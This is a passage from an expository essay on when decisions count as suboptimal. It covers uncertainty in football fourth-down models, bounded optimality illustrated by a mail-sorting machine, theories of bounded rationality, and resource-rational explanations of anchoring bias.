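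Resampling can give ranges that are too narrow. In the toy game, Brill and colleagues found that when they resampled individual plays, ranges that should have contained the true chance of winning 90% of the time did so only 60% of the time. Resampling games and then plays within them raised this to 76%. They reached 90% only by drawing about a third as many games each time, which made the ranges 6.3 percentage points wide on average.

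A larger estimated advantage isn't always a more certain one, as four of the real plays that Brill and colleagues analysed show:

| Play | Better option by the estimate | Estimated gain in chance of winning (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriots against Colts, 2023 | Go for it | 1.1 | −4 to 5 |
| Bears against Jets, 2022 | Field goal | 4.2 | −2 to 5 |
| Ravens against Jets, 2022 | Punt | 1.3 | 0 to 3 |
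| Raiders against Rams, 2022 | Go for it | 2.9 | 0 to 5 |

The Bears' field goal had the largest estimated gain, yet going for it was better in 40% of the resampled models. Brill and colleagues were more confident about the Ravens' punt, although its estimated gain was much smaller. Baldwin had called the Patriots' decision a "strong" case for going for it, with a gain of 3.6 points, but the field goal was better in 44% of the resampled models.

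Brill and colleagues called a verdict confident if at least 83% of the models agreed with it, and uncertain if fewer than 67% did. For fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, 48% of the verdicts were confident and 27% were uncertain. These figures probably overstate how much we know. Resampling captures the uncertainty from having a limited number of games, but not errors caused by a flaw that all the models share, such as having no information about which play the coach had in mind.

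### One kick

In an invented case, a coach kicks on fourth down although a model gives the team a 52% chance of winning if it goes for it and 50% if it kicks. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 3 percentage points in favour of kicking to 7 in favour of going for it.

If the criterion is to choose the option with the higher *estimated* chance of winning, the kick was suboptimal by two points, and the interval makes no difference. If the criterion is the *true* chance of winning, the kick was only probably suboptimal. With bell-shaped uncertainty, going for it would have the higher estimated chance of winning in about three-quarters of the resampled models. That is not enough to show that the coach clearly blundered, but it doesn't show that the two options were equally good either, since the interval also includes a loss of 7 points.

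The result of one game hardly shows whether the decision was right. The Raiders punted against the Rams in 2022 and lost to a 98-yard drive, but they could also have lost after going for it. If the true chances of winning were 52% with one choice and 50% with the other, we would need results from roughly 4,800 games with each choice for the difference to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

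The coach has to choose, however uncertain the estimate is. Suppose that kicking is known to give a 50% chance of winning, so that only the figure for going for it is uncertain, and treat the ends of the interval as the worst and best cases. Going for it has the higher expected utility, by 52 to 50. It is also the minimax regret choice, because it can turn out at most 3 percentage points worse than kicking, while kicking can turn out 7 points worse than going for it. Kicking is the maximin choice, because its 50% is better than the worst case of 47% for going for it. A coach who kicks for that reason needs to explain why the worst case should count for so much when a loss of 3 percentage points is less likely than a gain.

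Brill and colleagues think that analysts should neither penalise a coach nor recommend an option when the verdict is uncertain. Their point about penalties is more convincing, because unfair blame harms the coach and it makes sense to demand strong evidence first. But a coach still has to decide when analysts withhold a recommendation, and a two-point advantage that may not be real is a better guide than habit. Their 83% cut-off also comes from dividing the range between 50% and 100% into three equal parts, not from weighing the harm of unfair blame against the harm of overlooking a mistake.

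In September 2024 the Atlanta Falcons faced a decision close to the invented one. They were a point behind, with fourth down four yards from the Philadelphia Eagles' goal line. Brill and Wyner (2024), in *Fourth Down Conversion Frequencies Are Higher Than You Think*, estimated the gain from going for it at between −5 and 8 points, with a positive gain in 67% of their models. The Falcons kicked a field goal, which Brill and Wyner called reasonable. They were much more critical of the Cincinnati Bengals, who had punted eight days earlier on fourth and 5 while losing by six points near the end of a game.

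### A hundred kicks

Suppose the invented coach faces 100 such fourth downs and kicks every time. If the errors in the 100 estimates are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the interval for the average loss narrows to between 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points. We could then say with confidence that his habit had lost his team about two wins, even though we couldn't tell which kicks were mistakes.

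The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model, trained on the same games, produces all the estimates. If half of the variance in each error is common to every play, the interval for the average over 100 kicks still runs from about −1.6 to 5.6 points. That range includes zero, so it remains unclear which choice was better on average.

The way the league records distances may introduce the same error into several studies. "Fourth and 1" can mean an inch or a full yard, and the coach can see which it is. If coaches go for it when they need an inch and kick when they need a yard, an analyst who uses the average success rate will overestimate what they gave up by kicking. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen, 2023) describes work by Michael Lopez that takes this into account. Lopez still found coaches too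 cautious, but thought earlier studies may have exaggerated the problem.

The evidence that coaches kick too often is nevertheless strong. When Brill and colleagues excluded every fourth down on which they weren't confident of the best choice, coaches had chosen correctly on 91% of the plays where they should have kicked but only 49% of those where they should have gone for it. Random errors in the estimates are unlikely to produce such a large gap. Romer had found the same tendency two decades earlier with different data and a different measure of value.

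### What coaches do now

Coaches have since become much bolder. Teams averaged a record 30.75 fourth-down attempts in the 2025 season, compared with 16.72 ten years earlier, according to PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*. The season has grown from 16 games to 17, so attempts per game rose by about 73%. In October 2026 the Detroit Lions' coach, Dan Campbell, went for it on his own 24-yard line late in a game against the Green Bay Packers. The Chicago Bears' coach was going for it even more often than Campbell, according to *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more than Dan Campbell* (Smith, 2026).

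This is roughly what Romer expected to see if coaches had been making mistakes. Coaches may plausibly have misjudged the odds. Brill and Wyner asked nine members of a fantasy football league how often teams succeed on fourth and 5, and their average guess was 36%, but the actual rate was about 43%. Coaches' incentives may also have changed, though. If owners and fans no longer blame a coach for a failed attempt, a coach who cares about his reputation will go for it more often even if he has learned nothing about the odds.

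The statistician Nate Sandholtz and his colleagues studied those motives by assuming that each coach's choices were optimal for some unknown attitude to risk, then inferring that attitude from the choices. *Risk it or kick it?*, an article from Sandholtz's university, BYU, reports that coaches have grown bolder but are still more cautious than they would be if they cared only about the chance of winning. The method can't show that the coaches' choices are mistakes, because it assumes they are optimal.

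Punting has also declined, from 4.2 punts per team per game in 2023 to 3.5 in 2025, with a week of the season left. NBC Sports' *Punts are at an all-time low* attributes this partly to analytics, but also to new kickoff rules that let teams start further forward and to kickers who can score from longer range. So a coach may punt less without being any more willing to go for it on fourth down.

Teams that go for it more often don't always make better decisions. The Seattle Seahawks made 90 fourth-down attempts from 2021 to 2025, the fewest in the league and less than half of Detroit's 198, yet PFF found that their decisions agreed with its model.

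## A mail-sorting machine: a standard for agents with limited computation

An endgame tablebase ranks chess moves, and a win-probability model ranks football plays, without regard to how hard it is to find the best one. That is why Maya's use of the clock had to be judged separately from her hurried move. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposes a standard that includes an agent's limits from the start. It compares the whole program a machine runs with the other programs the same machine could run. The paper applies this standard to a machine that sorts letters by zip code while new letters keep arriving.

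### Four standards

Perfect rationality is the most demanding standard they considered. A perfectly rational agent always takes the act with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed so far. It doesn't have to know everything, so a smudged address may leave it unsure of the right bin, but it must work out what to do instantly. No real machine can do that except in trivial environments.

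Calculative rationality drops the demand for speed. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the act that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game meets this standard, even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long and loses on time.

Under metalevel rationality, the agent also chooses how to think. For each decision, it finds the best combination of a computation and the act it leads to, counting the time the computation takes. But comparing computations also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. Programmers use rough versions of this approach, such as rules for how far ahead a chess program should look, with no guarantee that the rules are the best ones.

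Bounded optimality puts no condition on any single act or computation. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine, averaged over the situations that the machine may face. Write *M* for the machine, *L* for the finite set of programs it can run, and *p(E)* for the probability of each environment *E*. The value of a program *l* is

V(*l*) = Σ *p(E)* · U(what happens when *M* runs *l* in *E*)

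where U is the utility of the whole resulting history. A bounded-optimal program is any *l* in *L* that maximises V(*l*). A perfectly rational agent maximises the same quantity over every conceivable way of responding to observations, including those that no program on *M* could carry out in time.

At least one program in a finite set must be the best, and the machine can run it by definition, so the machine can always meet this benchmark. But the best program may still be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian considered a computer with 8 megabytes of memory playing tournament chess against grandmasters. Its memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected score, but nobody knows which.

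### Sorting the letters

The mail sorter is simple enough for a proof. The machine scans a letter and runs one or more neural networks on the image. Each network takes a fixed time and picks the right bin with a known probability. The deadline is the arrival of the next letter, which a signal marks. The machine then immediately uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished. A letter scores 1 in the right bin, 0 in a wrong bin, and something in between in the reject bin.

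If the deadline is always the same, the best program runs one network, the most accurate that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount *c*, the best program runs the one network with the highest accuracy minus *c* times its run time. When the deadline is random, it may be better to run several networks one after another, so that the machine has a quick answer in reserve while it works on a better one.

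Russell and Subramanian illustrate the calculation with three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in a ten-second period. If the machine runs the procedures in that order, it has no answer for the first 2 seconds, an answer worth 0.2 for the next 5, and an answer worth 0.5 for the last 3. The third procedure does not finish within the ten seconds, so the program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the 5-second procedure alone is also worth 0.25, so the sequence has no advantage in this case.

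Running networks in sequence helps when a quick network is already fairly accurate. In their simulation, Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for *t* seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9*t*), which is 59% after one second, 83% after two and 93% after three. With the same ten-second deadline, and no points for an unanswered letter, the best single network is the two-second one, worth 0.67, while running the one-second network and then the three-second one is worth 0.74.

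The simulation used 40 networks, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds, and random gaps between letters. The best sequence and the best single network both achieved their highest scores at about six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% higher with no extra hardware. The sequence also handled more variable gaps better than the single network did.

By this criterion a sorter that runs only one network is suboptimal, and we know by roughly how much. But Russell and Subramanian proved only that their program was the best sequence of the given networks. Their definition of the machine excluded other programs, such as one that looks at the handwriting first and then picks a network to suit it. If the same chip could run such a program, the best sequence might be suboptimal too, so the judgment depends on the option set, as it did for Dr Jill's prescription.

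They also worked out how far a program can fall short of the optimum if the machine has to learn from experience. Its networks may be less accurate than others with the same run time, and it may put them in a poor order because its estimates of their accuracy are wrong. If each network is within ε of the best for its run time, and each estimate is within δ of the truth, the program's value is within ε + 2δ of the optimum. For example, if the networks are within 1 percentage point and the estimates within half a point, the loss is at most 2 points.

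### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality permits few general results, because a small change to the chip may change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore borrowed an idea from the theory of algorithms, where researchers study how quickly running time grows as problems get larger and ignore constant factors. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is some constant *k* such that, on a machine *k* times faster (or with *k* times more memory), it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. The main version of the definition requires this for the worst case among all environments above a certain level of complexity.

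The weaker standard makes it possible to construct programs that do well under any kind of time pressure. Such a program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. None of the three procedures above finishes within 1 second, so the program starts with the 2-second procedure, runs it again for the 4-second deadline, and then runs the 7-second procedure. On a machine four times faster, it has an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine has an answer worth 0.2 after 2 seconds and one worth 0.5 after 7, so the program on the faster machine does at least as well whenever the deadline falls.

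Whether meeting this weaker standard excuses a program depends on the size of *k* and on whether the user can get a faster machine. Russell and Subramanian would be satisfied with a program that met the standard unless *k* were enormous. But a post office that can't replace its sorter doesn't benefit from a program that would be excellent on a machine four times faster. The program may still perform much worse than the best one for the machine the post office has.

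### From acts to programs

The British statistician I. J. Good had offered a partial answer in 1971. He distinguished perfect rationality, which he called "type I", from "type II" rationality, which he defined as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian read this definition as applying to one decision at a time. On that reading, a type II chess player with a time limit for each move must run whichever search, of all those that could finish in time, leads to the best move. Identifying that search could take far longer than running it.

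A player who settled for a rough rule about where to search would fail this test, since some other search would have been better for that move. The rule makes sense only if we consider all the positions in which the player will use it. Russell and Subramanian concluded that the standard has to apply to the program, because that is what a designer controls. They acknowledged that Good may have been thinking of designs too, although he discussed single decisions.

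Limits can also change which outcome rational players reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If players with unlimited reasoning know how many rounds they will play, betrayal in every round is the only stable outcome. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem showing that if the players are simple programs with limited memory, a stable outcome exists in which they mostly cooperate.

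*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) gives a newer argument against demanding the best act on every occasion. It studies a decision maker who knows how a signal comes about but must still calculate what it implies. If a standard conjecture about computational complexity holds, no efficient procedure can find the best act after every signal from every possible source, unless one act is best in every state. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

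Settling for nearly the best act doesn't help if the guarantee must cover every signal. Dr Jill's drug A is worth 80 in either state, while B and C are each worth 100 in one state and, say, 1 in the other. By always giving A, she secures at least 80% of the best expected value without reading any test results. According to Liu's theorem, no efficient procedure can guarantee her even 81% after every possible result of every possible test. If the guarantee only has to hold for most signals, weighted by how likely they are, she can get close to the optimum by simulating the test many times, provided that the test has a limited number of possible results. Without a limit on the number of results, the problem stays hard.

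### Is the misrouted letter a mistake?

Suppose the mail sorter runs the one-second network and then the three-second one, which is the better program in the ten-second example. Once, the next letter arrives after three and a half seconds, before the second network has finished. The machine therefore uses the first network's answer, which has only a 59% chance of being right, and sends the letter to the wrong bin. A sorter with just the two-second network would have had an 83% chance of being right. But changing the program to suit this letter would lower the average over all letters from 0.74 to 0.67.

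Herbert Simon called behaviour procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". By that standard, the machine did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022), he argues that we should judge acts and procedures separately, each by whether it was the best of its kind. He imagines a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, has three stars, lies within five miles of a conference and includes breakfast. This may be an excellent way to choose a room, but it may also lead her to turn down a much better room at $100 because it is six miles away, and to book a barely acceptable one at $149. Thorstad says that her procedure was rational but her booking was not.

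His best evidence is how people react when someone points out such a result. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. It may be sensible not to check every easy sum, since checking takes effort and quick answers are usually right. Yet people who learn of their error withdraw the answer instead of defending it on the grounds that their policy on checking was good.

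Separate verdicts suit the word "suboptimal" better than they suit "irrational", which criticizes the agent. Thorstad describes a mother who is so occupied with paying for food and electricity that she borrows more than she can repay, and her family loses its home. He thinks she divided her attention rationally but the loan was irrational, because her family can blame her for it. That inference is doubtful, since her family may blame her because of what happened to them, and people can deserve blame for choices that were not irrational. His example still shows why the choice of verdict matters. If society owes housing only to people who did not become homeless through their own irrational choices, she has a claim when we judge how she divided her attention, but not when we judge the loan.

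When we judge an act separately, we still have to decide what information to judge it by. The scanned image of the misrouted letter may have contained everything needed to read the zip code. Following the first network and sending the letter to that bin was a mistake given all that the image implied, but it was the best act available given what the machine had computed by the deadline. The laboratory result in John's unopened chart raised the same question, except that here the missing information was already inside the machine.

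Another philosopher, Thomas Icard, starts from the procedure. His *Resource Rationality* describes an approach to rational choice based on the good use of finite resources. Psychologists also use this approach to explain human judgement. *Cost theoretic vs. panoramic approaches to resource rationality, after Icard (2025)*, a reader's notes on his work, lists two ways of comparing programs. The cost-theoretic way weighs each program's performance on its task against an estimate of the resources it uses. It is easy to apply but conceptually less clear than the alternative, which Icard calls panoramic.

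The penalty for the mail sorter's computing time must be estimated carefully because it determines which network is best. The best single network takes three seconds if the penalty is 0.05 points per second, but two seconds if it is 0.2. Someone who simply assumes a penalty can therefore make either network look suboptimal. When the deadline is the arrival of the next letter, nobody has to assume a penalty, because a slow network loses points by failing to finish in time.

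### Deciding how to decide

When thinking uses up limited time and computing power, the choice of how to think also needs a standard. Thorstad illustrates the problem with a person deciding how much to save for retirement this year. At first her options are sums of money. But she could also choose a method for deciding, so her options should include methods. She could also think about which method to use, and there are several ways of doing that too. Each reason for adding one level of options is also a reason for adding the next, so the description of her problem is never complete.

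Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser in 1988, and Barton Lipman in 1991, tried to end the series by treating the agent's real problem as the limit of all these problems. According to Thorstad, Lipman's model reaches a problem, usually after uncountably many steps, that already includes every option for acting or deliberating. The best option in that problem determines what to do at all the lower levels. Mongin later examined whether, from some level upwards, rational deliberation always ends in the same act. He found that a solution exists only if the agent's procedure leads to the same act in every state of the world. A saver with such a procedure would save the same amount whatever she learned about her pension.

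Thorstad objects that such limits have little to do with the problems of a bounded agent, who can barely manage two or three levels. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that at some point the agent should stop deliberating and take an option that is good enough. Thorstad replies that an agent may also have to deliberate about what counts as good enough, and that acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result.

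His own solution is to treat each level as a separate problem with its own best answer. The saver has a best sum to save and a best method for choosing it, and neither has to be settled before the other. At high levels the best answer is probably to do nothing, since the effort of thinking about how to think about how to think would outweigh any gain. People may not face those levels at all, because they can't act on such remote considerations. At the lower levels they can often rely on feelings, such as unease about an answer that came too easily. This solution explains how each level can have a right answer, but not how the saver can find it.

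Judging programs from outside, by their average score, removes the regress for the machine. If a program spends half a second choosing between networks, that half-second is part of its running time, and wasting it lowers that score. We don't need a further standard for how the program chooses.

The designer still has to choose the program, though, and also has limited time. This is not very hard for the mail sorter. Russell and Subramanian proved that at least one best sequence runs its networks in order of increasing accuracy, which leaves about 1.1 trillion possible sequences for 40 networks. Their method finds the best one in a number of steps proportional to the networks' total run time multiplied by the square of their number, or about 1.3 million. The designer does this once, and the sorter uses the result for every later letter. The number of possible programs for the chess computer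 has 20 million digits, so nobody can search them all, and the engineers have to decide when to stop looking.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) similarly objects that bounded optimality moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, who may then run into the same paradoxes. This is a good objection to bounded optimality as advice, but a weaker one to bounded optimality as a benchmark, because a chess program is suboptimal if a better one would fit in the same memory, even if no engineer could have found it.

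### Learning which advice to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a standard that a limited agent could meet. They start from Savage's problem of betting on a remote digit of π. Suppose an agent can have either the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is worth 0 or 1, or a certain payment of 0.6. Because ordinary decision theory assumes *logical omniscience*, which Savage questioned, it can only recommend calculating the digit and choosing accordingly. If the agent can't do that and has no better way to guess than tossing a coin, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

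According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Good had suggested a way to avoid the difficulty. The bettor imagines an accomplice who knows the digit but reveals too little to determine it, so the uncertainty is about what the accomplice knows rather than about mathematics. A later theory, *Logical Induction* (2016), dealt directly with probabilities for mathematical claims. One of its aims was to let an agent refine those probabilities just enough to make the right decision clear.

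Oesterheld and colleagues took a different approach, based on learning. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Every time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It also has a stock of hypotheses, such as every rule that a computer can work out within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational, by their criterion, if it meets two conditions:

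- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and the hypothesis must fail the tests. Failing means that its total rewards fall further and further behind its total promises.

To see how the conditions work together, suppose that in each round the agent can take either a new remote digit of π or a guaranteed payment *x*, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly *x*. It never fails a test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Following it earns about 0.5 on average unless the agent can predict the digits, so the estimates must also eventually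 be at least 0.49. Further hypotheses promising 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this minimum to 0.5.

The agent must therefore estimate at least 0.5 or *x*, whichever is larger, and the first condition means that it must earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and the payment when *x* is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The agent thus treats the digits like coin tosses, although each has a fixed value that a sufficiently powerful computer could calculate.

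Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computer can meet this criterion by running an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has accumulated. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, but small allowances let them try again occasionally. The auction takes slightly more computing than the hypotheses do. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, no agent can meet the criterion within the same time limit as its hypotheses.

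Oesterheld and colleagues also explain why they did not use regret as their benchmark. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it does not. An agent that takes the certain 0.5 could have had 1 from the other option, and an agent that takes the other option gets 0 when it could have had 0.5. The regret is 0.5 in both cases, so by this measure both choices are equally suboptimal. Under their criterion, the agent learns to take the certain 0.5, which is the most it can get. An agent that could toss a coin hidden from its environment could reduce its average regret, but they think it implausible that rationality requires this, because minimising regret can mean earning less.

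The criterion's weakness is that it applies only in the long run. The agent doesn't have to treat the digits as coin tosses from the beginning, and could waste its first billion choices and still count as rational. So no finite record of an agent's choices can show that it has failed the criterion.

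## Anchoring on a first guess: a bias defended as an efficient use of effort

The designer of a mail sorter can time each network and measure how often it is right. Some psychologists apply the same kind of standard to people, although mental operations, and the time and effort they take, are much harder to observe. One of their main test cases is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting value.

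In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. Participants gave higher estimates when the wheel had stopped on a high number, even though the number had nothing to do with the United Nations. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value, the anchor, and adjust it using what they know, but usually not enough. People also come up with their own anchors. Someone guessing the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 100 °C and adjust downwards for the thin air.

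Many researchers took anchoring as evidence that people are irrational, since a random number should not affect an estimate. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) proposed instead that people stop adjusting when further thought is no longer worth the time.

### When to stop adjusting

In their model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change. The person adopts the new value if it seems more plausible than the current one, and only some of the time if it seems less plausible (half the time, for example, if it is half as plausible). Statisticians use the same procedure to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. After enough steps the anchor has no effect on the result, but Lieder and colleagues found that estimates can be reasonably accurate long before that. Because every step takes time,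 it may be best to stop while the estimate is still biased towards the anchor.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the first guess is wrong by 100, each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and each step costs as much as 2 units of error. The total loss after *n* steps is

L(*n*) = 100 × 0.8ⁿ + 2*n*

The first step removes 20 units of error and is clearly worthwhile. The eleventh reduces the error from 10.7 to about 8.6, which just justifies the effort. A twelfth would remove only 1.7 units, so it is best to stop after 11 steps. If the effort of each step counts as much as 4 units of error, it is best to stop after 8 steps, with an error of about 16.8.

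| Steps | Error left | Total loss at 2 per step | Total loss at 4 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 16.8 | 32.8 | 48.8 |
| 11 | 8.6 | 30.6 | 52.6 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 41.2 | 81.2 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the estimate after 11 steps is suboptimal, because a twelfth step would improve it. Stopping there is optimal if the criterion also includes a penalty of 2 for each step of thinking. The estimate is statistically biased in either case, since it tends to err toward the anchor.

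People don't know how far their first guess is from the truth, so they can't calculate how much the next step would help. In the model, they therefore take the number of steps that works best on average for problems of that kind. Because that number stays the same however far the anchor is from the truth, the bias should grow in proportion to the distance. Someone who always takes 11 steps ends up with an error of 17.2 if the first guess is off by 200. People should also adjust less when time matters more, and adjust more when errors matter more. If errors matter twice as much in the original example, it is best to take 14 steps, which leave an error of 4.4.

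### Predicting when a commuter boards the bus

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues, 2018) reports two online experiments that tested these predictions. Participants predicted when a commuter would board a bus. They saw the timetable, ten earlier departure times and the time he reached the stop, and they knew he sometimes missed the first bus and took the second.

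Each participant made 20 predictions in each of four conditions. A prediction could earn up to 100 points, which were worth one cent in the first experiment. One condition had no penalty, one took away 30 points for every second participants took, one took away 10 points for every unit of error on the timeline, and one had both penalties. There was no deadline.

The researchers excluded six of the 30 participants in the first experiment for misunderstanding the task. The experiment supplied no anchor, so the researchers inferred one from the pattern of errors. Participants overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones, as if they had started from a guess of about 7.5 minutes and moved 41% of the way to the right answer.

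The second experiment had 60 participants, and the researchers excluded 17. Before each prediction, participants had to say whether the commuter would leave before or after a particular time, which was three minutes after either the first or the second bus was due.

The researchers measured adjustment as the percentage of the distance from the inferred anchor to the correct answer:

| Penalties | Adjustment, no anchor supplied | Adjustment, anchor supplied |
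|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

In both experiments, participants adjusted most when only errors were penalized and least when only time was, as the model predicts. In the first experiment, the time penalty reduced the average adjustment from 51% to 31%, and the error penalty raised it from 32% to 50%. The effects were smaller in the second experiment, where the time penalty reduced the adjustment from 37% to 28%. The error penalty raised it from about 27% to 38% according to the figures for the four conditions, but the paper's text gives 31% and 34%.

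Lieder and colleagues also found that errors grew with the distance from the anchor and that a later anchor led to later predictions. A fixed bias, such as always moving 40% of the way to the right answer, would produce both patterns, so neither is evidence that people weigh effort against accuracy. A fixed bias would not change with the penalties, however. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich had argued that people adjust only from anchors they generate themselves, but in the second experiment penalties affected adjustment from supplied anchors too.

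The percentages are less useful for judging how close people came to the optimum. The delays were partly random, so even an ideal forecaster would have overestimated the shortest and underestimated the longest, and nobody could have reached 100%. When errors carried no penalty, participants could not earn anything by thinking. Someone who cared only about points and time would have clicked immediately, but participants still adjusted by 20 to 44%. They may have wanted to be right for its own sake, which would be consistent with the model but adds a benefit that the researchers did not set or measure.

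It is also unclear whether participants started from the anchors they were given. In the paper's example, the two buses, and so the two anchors, were 20 minutes apart. Yet the average prediction was only two minutes later with the high anchor than with the low one, and the inferred starting points were three minutes apart. Participants may have treated the supplied time as a weak hint and started from somewhere else.

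Lieder and colleagues acknowledged that, because they tested two levels of each penalty, they could not tell whether people adjust gradually to changes in cost or switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating. People can also respond to costs in the right direction and still stop too early or too late. Chess players, for example, think longer when thinking is worth more, but Howard's study suggests that many think for too long.

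In a summary of his research, Lieder (2020) claims to refute the view that anchoring shows people to be fundamentally irrational. The bus experiments partly support that claim, since a biased estimate is no longer enough to prove irrationality. But they don't establish that participants made the best use of their time. The 2018 paper concluded more cautiously that anchoring "might not be a cognitive bias after all".

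### A general method

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this kind of explanation into a method for studying the mind. It has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that a mental ability solves.
2. Specify the mental operations that people could use to solve it, and what those operations cost.
3. Work out which method makes the best trade-off between good results and low costs.
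4. Compare the method's predictions with what people do.
5. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions about the problem or the mind and repeat the process, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

The third step applies bounded optimality, the standard for the mail sorter's program, to the human brain. For a single judgement or decision, the best method is the *h* that maximises

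E[u(result of *h*)] − E[cost of *h*]

among all the methods that the person's brain can carry out. Here u is the value of the resulting judgement or decision, and the cost is what the person gives up by spending time and mental resources on it.

Lieder and Griffiths say that people rarely have to solve this equation themselves, because evolution, learning and childhood development have already equipped them with good methods. This is how they avoid the regress of deciding how to decide. They also relax the standard to allow for ignorance, requiring only that a method do well on average across the environments consistent with a person's experience and evolutionary history.

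Researchers have used the method to explain several other apparent mistakes. Suppose one button pays out 70% of the time and another pays out 30% of the time. Always pressing the first would win 70% of the time, but people tend to press it only about 70% of the time, which wins 58%. A person would behave this way if they imagined a single outcome before each choice and pressed whichever button won. Lieder and Griffiths cite a calculation by Vul and colleagues that imagining one outcome gives the highest reward per unit of time if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. People should imagine more outcomes when the stakes are higher, and studies have found that they choose the better option more consistently when more money is at stake.

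Resource-rational analysis can also help explain where a satisficer's aspiration level comes from. Caplin and colleagues showed that satisficing is the best strategy for some problems in which information is costly, provided the aspiration level adapts to the situation. What counts as good enough then depends partly on the cost of looking further.

Its most impressive result is a strategy that researchers had not known about. Lieder and colleagues programmed a computer to find efficient strategies for choosing among bets whose payoffs are hidden until the player clicks on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the others, the efficient strategy was to look only at the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet whose payoff was high enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy for the kinds of problems where it was best. This is stronger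 evidence than an explanation of a known bias, because the researchers derived the strategy before looking for it in people's behaviour.

The method can also show that people are suboptimal, and by how much. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and agreed with the best strategy about 55% of the time. In another task, participants judged whether more dots were moving left or right, and chose when to answer. They collected too much information before answering, although psychologists have often accused people of thinking too little.

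### Choosing the costs to fit the data

After seeing what people did, a researcher can easily choose a cost that makes it optimal. In the worked example, stopping after 5 steps leaves an error of 32.8, but it is optimal if each step costs between 6.6 and 8.2 units. Stopping after 20 steps is optimal if each step costs between 0.23 and 0.29. Every stopping point is optimal for some cost, so a researcher who infers the cost from the stopping point can never find that a person stopped too early or too late. Sandholtz's method of inferring football coaches' attitudes to risk has the same limitation.

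In one of Epley and Gilovich's experiments, some participants had to remember eight letters while they made their estimates, and they adjusted less from their first guess than the others did. The rational model reproduced this difference only when the penalty for each step of adjustment was about 1,500 times higher for the participants who were remembering letters. The extra task plausibly made thinking harder, but no separate measurement showed by how much.

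In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs pointed out that researchers assume a shortage of time when they study decisions, a shortage of memory when they study remembering and a limit on the number of variables when they study reasoning. They worried that this freedom to choose the limit would lead to "just-so" explanations. They proposed assuming the same kind of limit everywhere, on how much information a mental system can carry. For example, a person with a large visual memory capacity can recall the fine details of a picture, but a person with a small capacity might remember only that it showed a boy eating an apple. Using one kind of limit leaves researchers less freedom, though they still have to determine the capacity and how much each kind of error matters.

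Lieder and Griffiths had acknowledged the danger in the article itself. They wrote that researchers should measure mental limits independently whenever possible and, when they have to estimate a limit from behaviour, should judge the model by whether it predicts behaviour it was not designed to explain. They also admitted that uncertainty about people's limits can make these models hard to disprove in practice.

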